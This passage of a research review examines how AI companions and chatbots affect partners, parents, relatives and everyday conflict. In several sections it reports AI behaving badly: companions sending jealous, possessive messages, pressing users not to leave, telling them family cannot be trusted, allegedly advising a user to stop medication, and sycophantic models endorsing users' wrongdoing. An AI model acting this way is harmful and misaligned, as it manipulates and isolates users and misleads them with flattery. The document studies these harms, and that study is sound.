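| They wish their partner behaved more like the AI | 50% | 60% |

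The summary may include lighter users in some of these figures, but its 68% and the main text's 88% both describe people who regularly chat with a companion. For the last statement, the main text also reports 63% for men and 53% for women among frequent users, and no mix of those two groups could average 50%. The safest conclusion is that at least half of frequent users wished their partner were more like the AI in some respect.

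Both sponsors have a declared interest in the subject. The Institute for Family Studies says its mission is to strengthen marriage and family life, and the Wheatley Institute aims to fortify "the key institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government". Their interest doesn't justify dismissing the data, which include results that don't suit them, such as the higher satisfaction. But it seems to influence the presentation. One heading in the summary makes the causal claim that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", which is withdrawn in the text below it.

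The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* has a similar problem in its account of the 2025 survey. It describes companion apps as strongly linked to a higher risk of depression. But Dolan's summary of the journal article reports that users scored only slightly higher on depression after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and that the effects were small.

### What users and partners describe

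Unlike the survey, interviews can show what came first in a particular couple. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had been romantically involved with an AI, including five with human partners. One was an American woman aged between 45 and 54 who had asked ChatGPT for workout advice. The conversation moved on to her unhappy marriage and grew into a romance, and she now hides her AI wedding ring from her husband. The marriage was in trouble before the romance began, as the selection view would predict, but the romance added a serious secret to it.

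Some users are happy with their human partner when they start using a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a member of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who wrote, "I love my boyfriend and we rarely have issues", but felt torn between him and a companion called Cipher. The writer feared that giving up Cipher would break the companion's heart. If that account is accurate, the companion created a conflict in a relationship that had been going well.

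A companion's messages can also put pressure on a couple. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that her AI companion's replies became jealous and suspicious when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". When she travelled to his city, the app sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. De Freitas and colleagues found similar appeals when users tried to say goodbye.

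Other users describe arrangements that work. One member of the Reddit forum wrote that her husband welcomes her AI relationship because he can see it changing her for the better, more than years of therapy did. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* said an AI companion fills "a different role versus a human husband or wife", and two people interviewed for *`My Dataset of Love'* said theirs did not interfere with their human relationships. In another couple from the privacy study, the girlfriend's jealousy led to new boundaries around the companion. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that some people reported disrupted relationships with partners and friends, while about 6% of posts described happy and affectionate AI relationships.

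These accounts show that companions can trouble a good relationship and that some couples live with them peacefully, but they can't show which is more common. Almost all of them also come from users, who have a motive to believe that their partners don't mind. In *AI Widows*, a married user who writes as holdingbothtruthsai is franker than most. The user acknowledges that a companion has a downside for the spouse, but suggests that it can sometimes relieve a partner by taking on feelings that the partner can't handle.

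Hardly any research includes the partners of people who use romantic companions, and no published study seems to have questioned both members of a couple about one partner's companion. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) showed that researchers can recruit both partners for a chatbot study, but it tested a chatbot meant to help couples open up to each other, which is a very different use. Until researchers question couples about romantic companions, accounts of what partners think will have to come mostly from therapists and anonymous posts.

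One such post caused an argument in South Korea over whether it was genuine. Kim (2026) retells it in *남편이 사람 아닌 것과 바람 났습니다…어떻게 받아들여야*, a news report whose title begins "My husband is having an affair with something that isn't human". The writer's husband had stopped talking to her after work, changed the password on his phone and turned the screen off whenever she came near. While he slept, she found that he had given Google's chatbot Gemini a woman's name and was telling it that only it excited him. He said he had only been role-playing, then locked himself in his room. If the story is true, he had been withdrawing from her for some time before she knew about the chatbot. A survey of users like him during that time would have recorded only that his partner was unaware.

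### Therapists, lawyers and divorce

Some therapists already have clients whose relationships are in trouble because of a chatbot. Szabó (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, reports that one person in couples therapy is jealous of a partner's ChatGPT and is considering divorce because of it. Szabó also describes Chris Smith, a married American with a two-year-old daughter, who proposed to his chatbot after learning that it would soon lose its memory of him. Máté Szondy and Adrienn Ujhelyi, who wrote a book chapter on AI and romantic relationships, say that the evidence on how AI affects couples so far consists of practitioners' observations.

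Those observations show what can go wrong but not how common it is, because people consult therapists when they already have problems. Therapists also differ in what they expect. Jill Manning, a marriage and family therapist in Colorado, told Deseret News that people need real relationships to develop emotionally, and she sees a romance with AI as an echo chamber. Her concern is reasonable for someone whose only relationship is with an AI companion, but it applies less clearly to someone who also has a human partner who disagrees with them.

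Nobody seems to have published data on how many couples separate or divorce because of an AI companion, or on whether users' relationships end more often than other people's. The Wheatley Institute's web page about *Secret Soulmates* links companion use to "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce", and Deseret News repeats the claim. But the survey measured stability with three questions and did not follow respondents to see whether they separated. People who score low on such scales are more likely to break up, but it is unknown how much more likely companion users are to do so.

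Divorce statistics are unlikely to show soon how often AI companions contribute to divorce. Many courts grant divorces without establishing who was at fault, so their records often give no reason. Reports from lawyers can also be misleading because they mix up different uses of AI. Stenlund (2026), in *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor*, describes American family lawyers who are frustrated with chatbots because clients use them for legal advice, which creates extra work and higher bills. Their complaint does not concern romantic companions. Kim reports that the head of HelloPrenup, an American company that sells prenuptial agreements online, keeps getting requests to count relationships with AI as infidelity. Those requests come from people about to marry, so they show that some couples are worried, not that companions have ended marriages.

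Even a reliable count of divorces involving a companion would be hard to interpret. If 15% of young couples include a regular user and companions have no effect on divorce, lawyers will still find a companion in about 15% of the divorces they handle for young couples. Some of those clients will sincerely blame the companion because one spouse was using it when the marriage ended. To show that companions contribute to divorce, researchers would have to find that people who start using one divorce more often than non-users whose marriages were equally unhappy at that point.

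## Parents, children and other relatives

A mother may lose something when her teenage son starts telling ChatGPT about his day instead of telling her. She can't accuse him of breaking a promise, as a wife could if she found her husband's AI girlfriend, because teenagers have always kept things from their parents. Studies of AI companions seldom capture a loss like hers because most include only users, though a few studies of teenagers have included their parents too.

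### What teenagers say

Robb and Mann (2025) found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, a figure that is often quoted. They surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that advises parents about media. Of these teenagers, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, including 13% who used them every day.

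Those figures depend on a broad definition of companions. The survey described them to teenagers as "digital friends or characters", which could include ChatGPT if used as a companion. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, which would inflate the figures.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *How Teens Use and View AI*, based on a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. Only 16% had ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot, and 12% had got emotional support or advice from one. Robb and Mann's 72% includes many teenagers who have only played with a companion, and their figures for specific uses are closer to Pew's. In their survey, 18% of all teenagers used companions for conversation or social practice, and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Both surveys therefore suggest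 that about one American teenager in eight turns to a chatbot for emotional support.

A third of the companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers, had at some point chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. Half of those who had done so did it only once or twice. The survey question didn't cover whom they would otherwise have talked to, and a boy who asks a chatbot about a girl he likes may never have considered asking his mother.

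In Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers, 80% of AI companion users spent more time with their friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. This gives little support to the description by the organisation's founder, in the press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), of a generation that is replacing human connection. But companions could still be taking time away from friends. A girl who used to spend fifteen hours a week with her friends, and now spends eight with them and five with a companion, would be counted in the 80%.

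Two-thirds of teenagers said that talking to an AI companion was less satisfying than talking to friends. Robb and Mann asked all the teenagers this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so about a quarter of the answers were guesses.

The complement view gets some support from the 39% of teenage users who said they had used social skills in real life after practising them with a companion, most often starting conversations. But 60% said they didn't use companions for practice, so almost everyone who practised reported using the skills, which is an implausibly high success rate for any kind of practice. The 39% probably reflects how many teenagers think they have practised, and is weak evidence that the practice worked. Fewer than one in ten users gave practising social skills as a reason for using companions.

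### What their parents know

Pew also surveyed the teenagers' parents (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*). 51% of the parents thought their child used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did, so at least a fifth of the teenage users (13 out of every 64) had a parent who didn't know. Three in ten parents weren't sure, and about four in ten had never talked to their child about chatbots.

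Parents may also know that their child uses ChatGPT without knowing that the child confides in it. Most parents accept chatbots for finding information or for schoolwork, but only 18% would be comfortable with their child getting emotional support or advice from one. A teenager who confides in a chatbot therefore has some reason to keep quiet about it. Among parents in lower-income households, the figure was 30%, perhaps because they find it harder to pay for other help.

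In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) try to explain what parents miss by comparing 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions in Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 in forums for parents. The researchers checked a language model's judgements against their own, then used it to sort the posts.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
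|---|---|---|
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Companions taking the place of people | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents worry about what they can see, such as sexual messages on a child's phone or chatting late at night. Parents tend to miss a child's complaint about a quarrel with a friend, because it looks like any other chat. They also rarely join in the conversation with the chatbot, which they described doing in only 3% of their posts, compared with 39% for limiting access and 37% for monitoring it.

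This is plausible, but the forums probably exaggerate the difference. A parent who has just found explicit messages urgently needs advice, while one who knows that a daughter talks to ChatGPT about her friends may see no reason to post. The teenagers and parents also came from different families, so nobody can check what any particular parent missed.

Teenagers and parents mentioned displacement equally often but meant different things by it. Teenagers described talking less to friends, parents and romantic partners. One wrote that they told their parents and friends nothing and confided only in ChatGPT. Parents mostly feared that their child would stop confiding in them. One asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might say no when a companion never will. Only 13 of the parents' posts raised the subject, so they illustrate the worry but can't be used to estimate how many parents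 share it.

### Closeness and conflict at home

Studies of adolescents haven't shown that heavy users of AI companions get on worse with their parents after they start using them, which would be evidence that companions harm that relationship. But several have found that the children most drawn to companions tend to have worse relationships or more distress already.

In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The chatbot was warm and promised always to be there in one conversation, and was kind but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings in the other. Of the children who stated a preference, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the other, and the rest liked both equally. Parents were more cautious about what they wanted for their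 children, but 53% also chose the warm one.

Children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than children who preferred the plainer one. Their average score was about 5 points lower on a scale with a standard deviation of about 10. This is a sizeable difference, though only about 35 children preferred the plainer chatbot. The children who preferred the warm chatbot were also more anxious. Everyone read the same two conversations on the same day, so the chatbots in the study can't have caused the worse relationships. Earlier use of other chatbots might have contributed, but the difference remained after adjustment for it. The selection view explains the result more simply, because a child who feels unwelcome at home has more reason to want a friendly chatbot. However, choosing between two printed conversations is very different from talking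 to a chatbot every night.

A much larger survey fits this interpretation. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21% of 39,761 Ontario pupils had asked AI for help with their feelings or relationships, including family relationships. Of those who had asked, 58% had serious emotional problems, compared with 29% of other pupils. They were also lonelier and felt they mattered less to others. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, says this doesn't mean AI is causing the problems. The published summary doesn't include a measure of how close the pupils were to their parents.

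Some children may lose nothing by telling a parent less. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, another survey of adolescents at a single point in time, found that those who reported emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. It suggests that children from invalidating or neglectful homes may look for predictable, non-judgemental replies. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't ask about their motives.

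Parents and friends who ignore teenagers in favour of their phones could also make them more dependent on AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a study of this possibility. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's silence may have contributed to it by spending time on their own phones.

To find out whether AI companions also damage these relationships, researchers would again have to begin studying families before the child uses a companion, and question parents and children separately. They would also need to compare them with families whose child never uses one, because most teenagers tell their parents less as they get older anyway.

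### What relatives lose

A survey of chatbot users can miss the loss to their relatives. Suppose that Marta's weekly call to her sister gives each of them one unit of comfort, and that an evening with ChatGPT gives Marta the same. If she stops calling and chats with ChatGPT instead, she will appear no worse off in the survey. But the total comfort has fallen from two units to one, because her sister has nothing to replace the call. If Marta likes the chatbot slightly better than the call, the survey will even show a benefit.

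Asking users better questions wouldn't solve this, because the person who has lost something isn't in the sample. Most of the experiments also leave that person out. The French trial found that people who had to talk to AI every day spent less time in person with friends and family, but nobody asked the friends and relatives whether they minded.

Parents can't help with problems they don't hear about. A father who never learns that other children are bullying his daughter can't speak to the school, even if a chatbot gave her good advice. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports Ha and colleagues' argument that adolescents who avoid difficult conversations with family and friends may not learn how to have them. Parents need practice at these conversations too, and a couple whose eldest child hasn't confided in them for three years may be clumsy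 when their second child wants to talk.

People also like being useful. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, some went back to asking relatives and friends for recipes and ideas. A grandmother who is asked for a recipe may get more out of the exchange than the grandson who asks.

A companion can also take over a relative's role more literally. *'She lifted me up'*, a study of Chinese users who create AI parents, opens with a question that a mother posted online: "If she is my daughter's mother, then who am I?" A mother in that position could be hurt even if her daughter visits as often as before, much as a wife may be hurt by her spouse's AI girlfriend even if it takes no time away from her. The daughter may have created the AI mother because she wanted something her own mother never gave her, in which case the relationship was already lacking, though the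 mother's hurt is still real.

Some companions' replies seem likely to make matters worse. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that companions sometimes claimed that only they truly understood the user, and that family or friends wouldn't understand or didn't deserve the user's trust. A user who partly believes this has a reason to tell relatives less, even when there is time to talk.

How much relatives lose in total when people talk to AI companions is unknown and easy to overstate. A relative misses out on a conversation only if the user would otherwise have talked to them, which is doubtful for a teenager's secrets. Some relatives would be glad of fewer calls. Relatives also aren't entitled to unlimited attention, and a man who phones an overbearing mother less often may be right to do so. These are reasons to measure the losses rather than ignore them, and researchers could do so quite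 cheaply by asking everyone in a randomised trial to name a parent, sibling or friend, and then sending that person a short questionnaire too.

### Relief for carers

A chatbot can also take over conversations that a relative is too tired to have. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, one parent used an AI to keep a son entertained during the chores, and another occasionally let one answer a talkative preschooler's questions. Other parents thought their children were learning from the AI. One described an autistic child who could sustain a conversation with an AI, and another described a five-year-old who spoke more fluently to an AI than to other children.

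These few anecdotes are mostly about young children, and the parents were judging how the child had benefited. Research on companions has hardly examined whether the parents themselves were less tired or more patient at bedtime.

AI companions may also help people who look after elderly relatives. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that companions can reduce loneliness among homebound people, and older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. If an elderly man can tell a chatbot the army stories he often repeats, the daughter who lives with him gets some time to herself and may be better company for him afterwards.

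If a daughter caring for her father rarely leaves the house, she has more contact with him than she can manage, and both may benefit from less. That wouldn't be true of a daughter who visits only on Sundays, and according to the commentary, replacing people with an AI companion may make it harder to return to human relationships. Researchers could settle much of this by lending companions to randomly chosen families in a trial and recording the carer's sleep, stress and hours with the relative, and the relative's loneliness.

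### Relatives of users who became delusional

The most detailed accounts from relatives concern people who lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. Many of these accounts come through the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, had a relative who spent three weeks in hospital against his will after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) says the group has around 200 members, including former users, friends and relatives.

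One member, Marie, has a mother who developed a close relationship with a chatbot. Her mother's attachment had begun to weigh on Marie's own friendships and marriage, and she values the group because she no longer has to wonder whether to bring the subject up again with a friend or whether her husband is tired of hearing about it. Another member, whose marriage ended after his wife came to believe that she was reaching spirits through ChatGPT, asked whether her wish to feel heard meant that he hadn't made her feel that way.

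Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that people had sent through a form on the group's website. Users wrote 95 of them. The other 90 came from people who knew a user, including 27 partners and 40 parents, siblings, children or other close blood relatives. The raters found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports.

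| What the report described | Users' own reports | Reports by relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 19% | 48% |
| Loss of insight into the illness | 22% | 60% |
| Symptoms still continuing | 6% | 27% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% |

The two columns describe different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether users notice how far they have withdrawn from their families. Some probably don't, and Morrin and colleagues point out that people in the middle of a delusion are less able to recognise it. Someone who still believes that a chatbot is alive is unlikely to report having been harmed by it, so the group hears about the worst current cases mainly from relatives. Relatives also have most reason to write when the user has stopped speaking to them.

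The form itself may have widened the gap, because people are much more likely to report what they are asked about. Relatives answered a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and isolation appeared again in the list of harms to tick. They were not asked why the person had used the chatbot, and only 8% of relatives mentioned companionship as a reason, compared with 32% of users.

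How the group finds people matters even more. Brisson began by searching Reddit for experiences like his relative's and messaging the people who had posted them. He contacted about 25 people in the first week, and of the ten or so who replied, six described a death or a stay in hospital. Such a search should turn up mostly serious cases, because people rarely post about a relative who uses a chatbot and is fine. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the group vets its members and works with lawyers who are suing AI companies. Morrin and colleagues coded the reports independently and describe them as an early signal, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

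Separate studies can also draw on the same families. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chat logs from the Human Line Project, from journalists and from a survey of people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. If the same case appears in news reports, research and court, the accounts can look like independent sources that confirm each other.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public notes that with 800 million users, this would be about 560,000 people. Delusions could therefore be very rare among users and still affect many families. But the estimate doesn't separate out people who would have become ill anyway, and there are surely many of them, since psychosis was fairly common before chatbots.

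### What families allege in court

Some families have sued Character.AI. Megan Garcia filed a case in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes him as becoming more isolated from people as he grew closer to a chatbot that repeatedly sent him possessive messages. Parents who filed a second suit in Texas that December allege that the site's chatbots alienated their children from them. One of the children, a 17-year-old, had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time. His parents allege that it replied with sympathy for children who kill their parents.

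Character.AI declined to discuss the Texas case while it was pending, but said it had safeguards for teenagers. In Florida the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects what its chatbots produce. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims on that ground, but did not decide whether they were true. Later that year the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which would end those cases without a finding about what caused any death.

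The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to a summary of their complaint in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, ChatGPT acted as his confidant over months of escalating conversations. The parents also allege that its replies drew him away from his family, for instance by suggesting that it knew him better than his brother did. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Asked about a later group of suits, OpenAI told the American radio network NPR that the cases were "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was working to improve how ChatGPT responds to people who need support.

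According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a mother alleged in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT had advised her son to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. The agency had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions.

Lawsuits can produce evidence that researchers rarely get. A court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal messages, which may show what a chatbot wrote about a boy's parents and whether the company's staff had foreseen it. One authentic log is enough to prove that a chatbot can give a particular reply, without relying on what the user remembers.

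The logs are less useful for showing why someone withdrew from a family. They contain the boy's account of life at home, but no direct record of what his parents said to him. The family's lawyers also choose which passages to quote in a complaint, while the company's lawyers will look for others, such as the messages that told him to seek help. A verdict for the family would concern only one person, and the jury would need only to find the claim more likely true than not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but this general finding can't rule out that a chatbot contributed to one person's death.

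Lawsuits also can't show how companions affect typical users. Families sue over a death or a catastrophe, and law firms look for such families. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2026), a page by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents some of them, describes relatives across the United States who have watched someone withdraw from people after intense chatbot use. If a million teenagers confided in chatbots and twenty families had cases this serious, all twenty might end up in the news, but lawsuits wouldn't show whether the other teenagers were telling their parents a little less than they used to, or a little more.

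## Does talking to a chatbot change how people treat one another?

People who talk to a chatbot may see their friends as often as before but treat them differently. On the complement view, they would treat their friends better, because they have practised putting their feelings into words and can think a quarrel through before reacting. On the displacement view, they would have less patience with their friends, because they have got used to replies that are instant, attentive and on their side.

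People are often poor judges of how they come across, so chatbot users' own impressions can't settle whether they treat others differently. The best test would be a randomised experiment in which researchers asked participants' friends how they had been treated, without telling them who had been using a chatbot. If the complement view is right, friends of the chatbot users would report better listening and readier apologies after some weeks, whereas if the displacement view is right, they would report more criticism and fewer apologies. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. Existing experiments measure what people intend to do, how they write to an imaginary person, or how they feel about the people they know.

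### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and the answer may affect whether they apologise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

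The paper, published in *Science*, is best known for finding that AI endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. The 49 seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of 51, 47 and the 48 reported for advice requests, and a percentage increase over the forum's 0% can't be calculated. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for human advisers. But these rates leave out noncommittal answers, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests. Newer models have also since replaced some of those tested, such as GPT-4o.

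Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of what they had done. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

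| Experiment | People | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (−10%) |

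The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Even so, one point is a large shift for one short conversation.

Flattery may not have caused the whole shift, because the comparison chatbot was critical and its criticism may have made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Greater willingness to apologise also isn't always an improvement. The forum had judged the imagined characters to be in the wrong, but some of the 800 people may have been right about their own quarrels.

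Replies had the same effect whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written them. A flattering friend could presumably do as much damage, but friends seem to flatter less, and they may know the other person. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still rated them as better advice and said they were more likely to return for more advice.

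All these ratings concern intentions, and the researchers did not check who later apologised. They came closest to measuring conduct when they asked participants to write a letter to the other person. In these letters, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. That is a big difference, but it is much easier to write a letter for a researcher than to send one.

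Other research on AI advice is mixed on how far people act on their intentions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to a person or getting no advice. The AI was more convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups made similar donations. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on matters including relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Sycophantic advice probably prevents some apologies, though fewer than the ratings of intentions suggest.

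Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who didn't, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but they felt about equally in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

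### Chatbots as relationship advisers

A chatbot can also help people see the other side of a quarrel. According to The Next Web, Keven Cotton said ChatGPT had helped him understand how he and his wife might have misread each other. He thought therapy had taught him to use it this way instead of looking for validation. In the same article, the writer Lindsey Hall discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining about her to ChatGPT and had told it he wasn't proud of her. She felt as if she were dating both him and a robot.

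Therapists quoted in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) accept that chatbots can help people soften a message. They object to using one to decide who is right, because it has only one side of the story, and to quoting its answers in an argument, because that leaves the partner feeling outnumbered. One of them, Steven Buchwald, suggests that users ask the chatbot what they might be missing. This is sensible advice, because a question about the other person's view is harder to answer with flattery than "Am I right?"

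*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot designed to help people with relationship problems. The researchers recruited 258 adults, most of them in Britain, who had a partner and a specific problem they wanted to work on. Half discussed their problem with Amanda, which had instructions to act as a therapist, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. The others spent a similar time writing about a recent disagreement, partly from the viewpoint of a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone.

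People who talked to the chatbot Amanda and people who did the writing task both improved on 13 of 14 measures. Two weeks later, they rated their communication about the problem about half a standard deviation higher than before, and they were slightly more satisfied with the relationship (by 0.17 standard deviations). The researchers had predicted that Amanda would help more than the writing task, but the results hardly differed. Right after the session, Amanda's users reported withdrawing less when their partner raised a problem than the writing group did, but this difference was no longer significant two weeks later.

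The trial had no group that did nothing, so it cannot prove that Amanda works. Many people might have felt better two weeks later without either activity. The writing task had improved relationships in earlier research, which is some reason to think that both activities helped. Only one partner in each couple took part, so nobody knows whether the other noticed any change.

The trial also provides little evidence about the couples most at risk, because Vowels and colleagues excluded people who reported violence, frequent emotional abuse or suicidal thoughts. Among the remaining participants, they found three conversations with a possible safety concern, and Amanda followed up on only one. When one participant wrote of feeling "like just giving up", Amanda didn't ask what that meant.

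If a chatbot is no better than a writing exercise, its main advantage may be that people stick with it. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, a study of ChatGPT's skills as a therapist, notes that completion rates for online relationship programmes fall to 6% without a human coach to encourage people to continue. A chatbot might provide that encouragement cheaply, though a single session with Amanda can't show whether it would.

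Another approach is to involve both partners. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a messaging app the researchers built for couples who argue by text. When someone types something aggressive, the app holds the message back and suggests a gentler wording. Users can also ask for help working out what each partner feels and needs. Couples had four staged arguments of up to 16 minutes about moderately difficult subjects, one without help and one with each of three versions of the app.

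The 31 people in the analysis rated their communication at a median of 5.71 out of 7 with either of the two versions that suggested new wording, compared with 5.00 without help. A version that only warned them about aggressive language made no significant difference. Many said the interruption gave them time to calm down. This is the most direct evidence that AI can help a couple during a quarrel, but the participants rated themselves and could see which version they had.

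Only 14 people completed the part of the study on real quarrels, too few for a statistical test, and some said they had no patience for long suggestions when they were angry. One participant worried that detailed help could make couples "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". The study didn't test whether couples argued better after they stopped using the app. Other tools are at an even earlier stage. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes one that lets people replay a quarrel with a simulated partner and try different responses, but only three experts have evaluated it so far.

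### Practising on a chatbot

Unlike advice about one quarrel, a new skill could improve all of someone's relationships. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to comfort others by practising on an AI. Each of 968 American adults had three short conversations with an AI character who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. After each of the first two conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach, some watched a short video by a communication expert, some did both and some did neither. The researchers scored participants on habits such as acknowledging feelings, asking to hear more and not giving unwanted advice.

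| Training between conversations | Average improvement, in standard deviations | People who clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The coaching had a large effect for something that took a few minutes. People who practised without training hardly improved, which is evidence against the idea that chatting with a companion improves social skills by itself. Companions seldom point out when a user has been dismissive or has changed the subject to themselves. Users also tend to get little practice at giving comfort, because the companion usually comforts them. Someone who spends a year confiding in Replika may get better at talking about feelings without getting any better at listening.

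Participants may have learned less than their scores suggest. GPT-4o both coached them and scored their messages, using the same list of habits, so they may partly have learned to write messages that GPT-4o scores highly. But people who compared pairs of conversations tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a participant's conversation after coaching to their conversation from before about two-thirds of the time.

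The experiment took place in one session of about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. Kumar and colleagues also point out that it didn't cover partners, relatives or close friends. A wife who has heard her husband give practical advice for twenty years may find it odd if he suddenly replies, "It sounds like you're feeling undervalued."

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust users' reports of their own skills. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the scorer agreed in only 9% of cases. People who rated themselves highly did no better than those who didn't. The Replika user's description of herself as "a better communicator" is therefore weak evidence that she had improved, though she may have been right.

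### Do chatbots raise expectations of people?

Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, argues that instant affirmation can teach people to expect constant reassurance and quick resolutions, which intimate relationships rarely provide. Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology researcher quoted by The Next Web, goes further, saying that patience, listening and compromise will atrophy if people substitute AI for real conversation. Neither claim is based on measurements of people's expectations or skills over time. At least half of frequent users of romantic companions say they wish their partner were more like the AI, which is consistent with both claims. But some of these users may have wanted a different sort of partner long before they tried an AI companion.

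The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,364 American adults were randomly assigned to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks.

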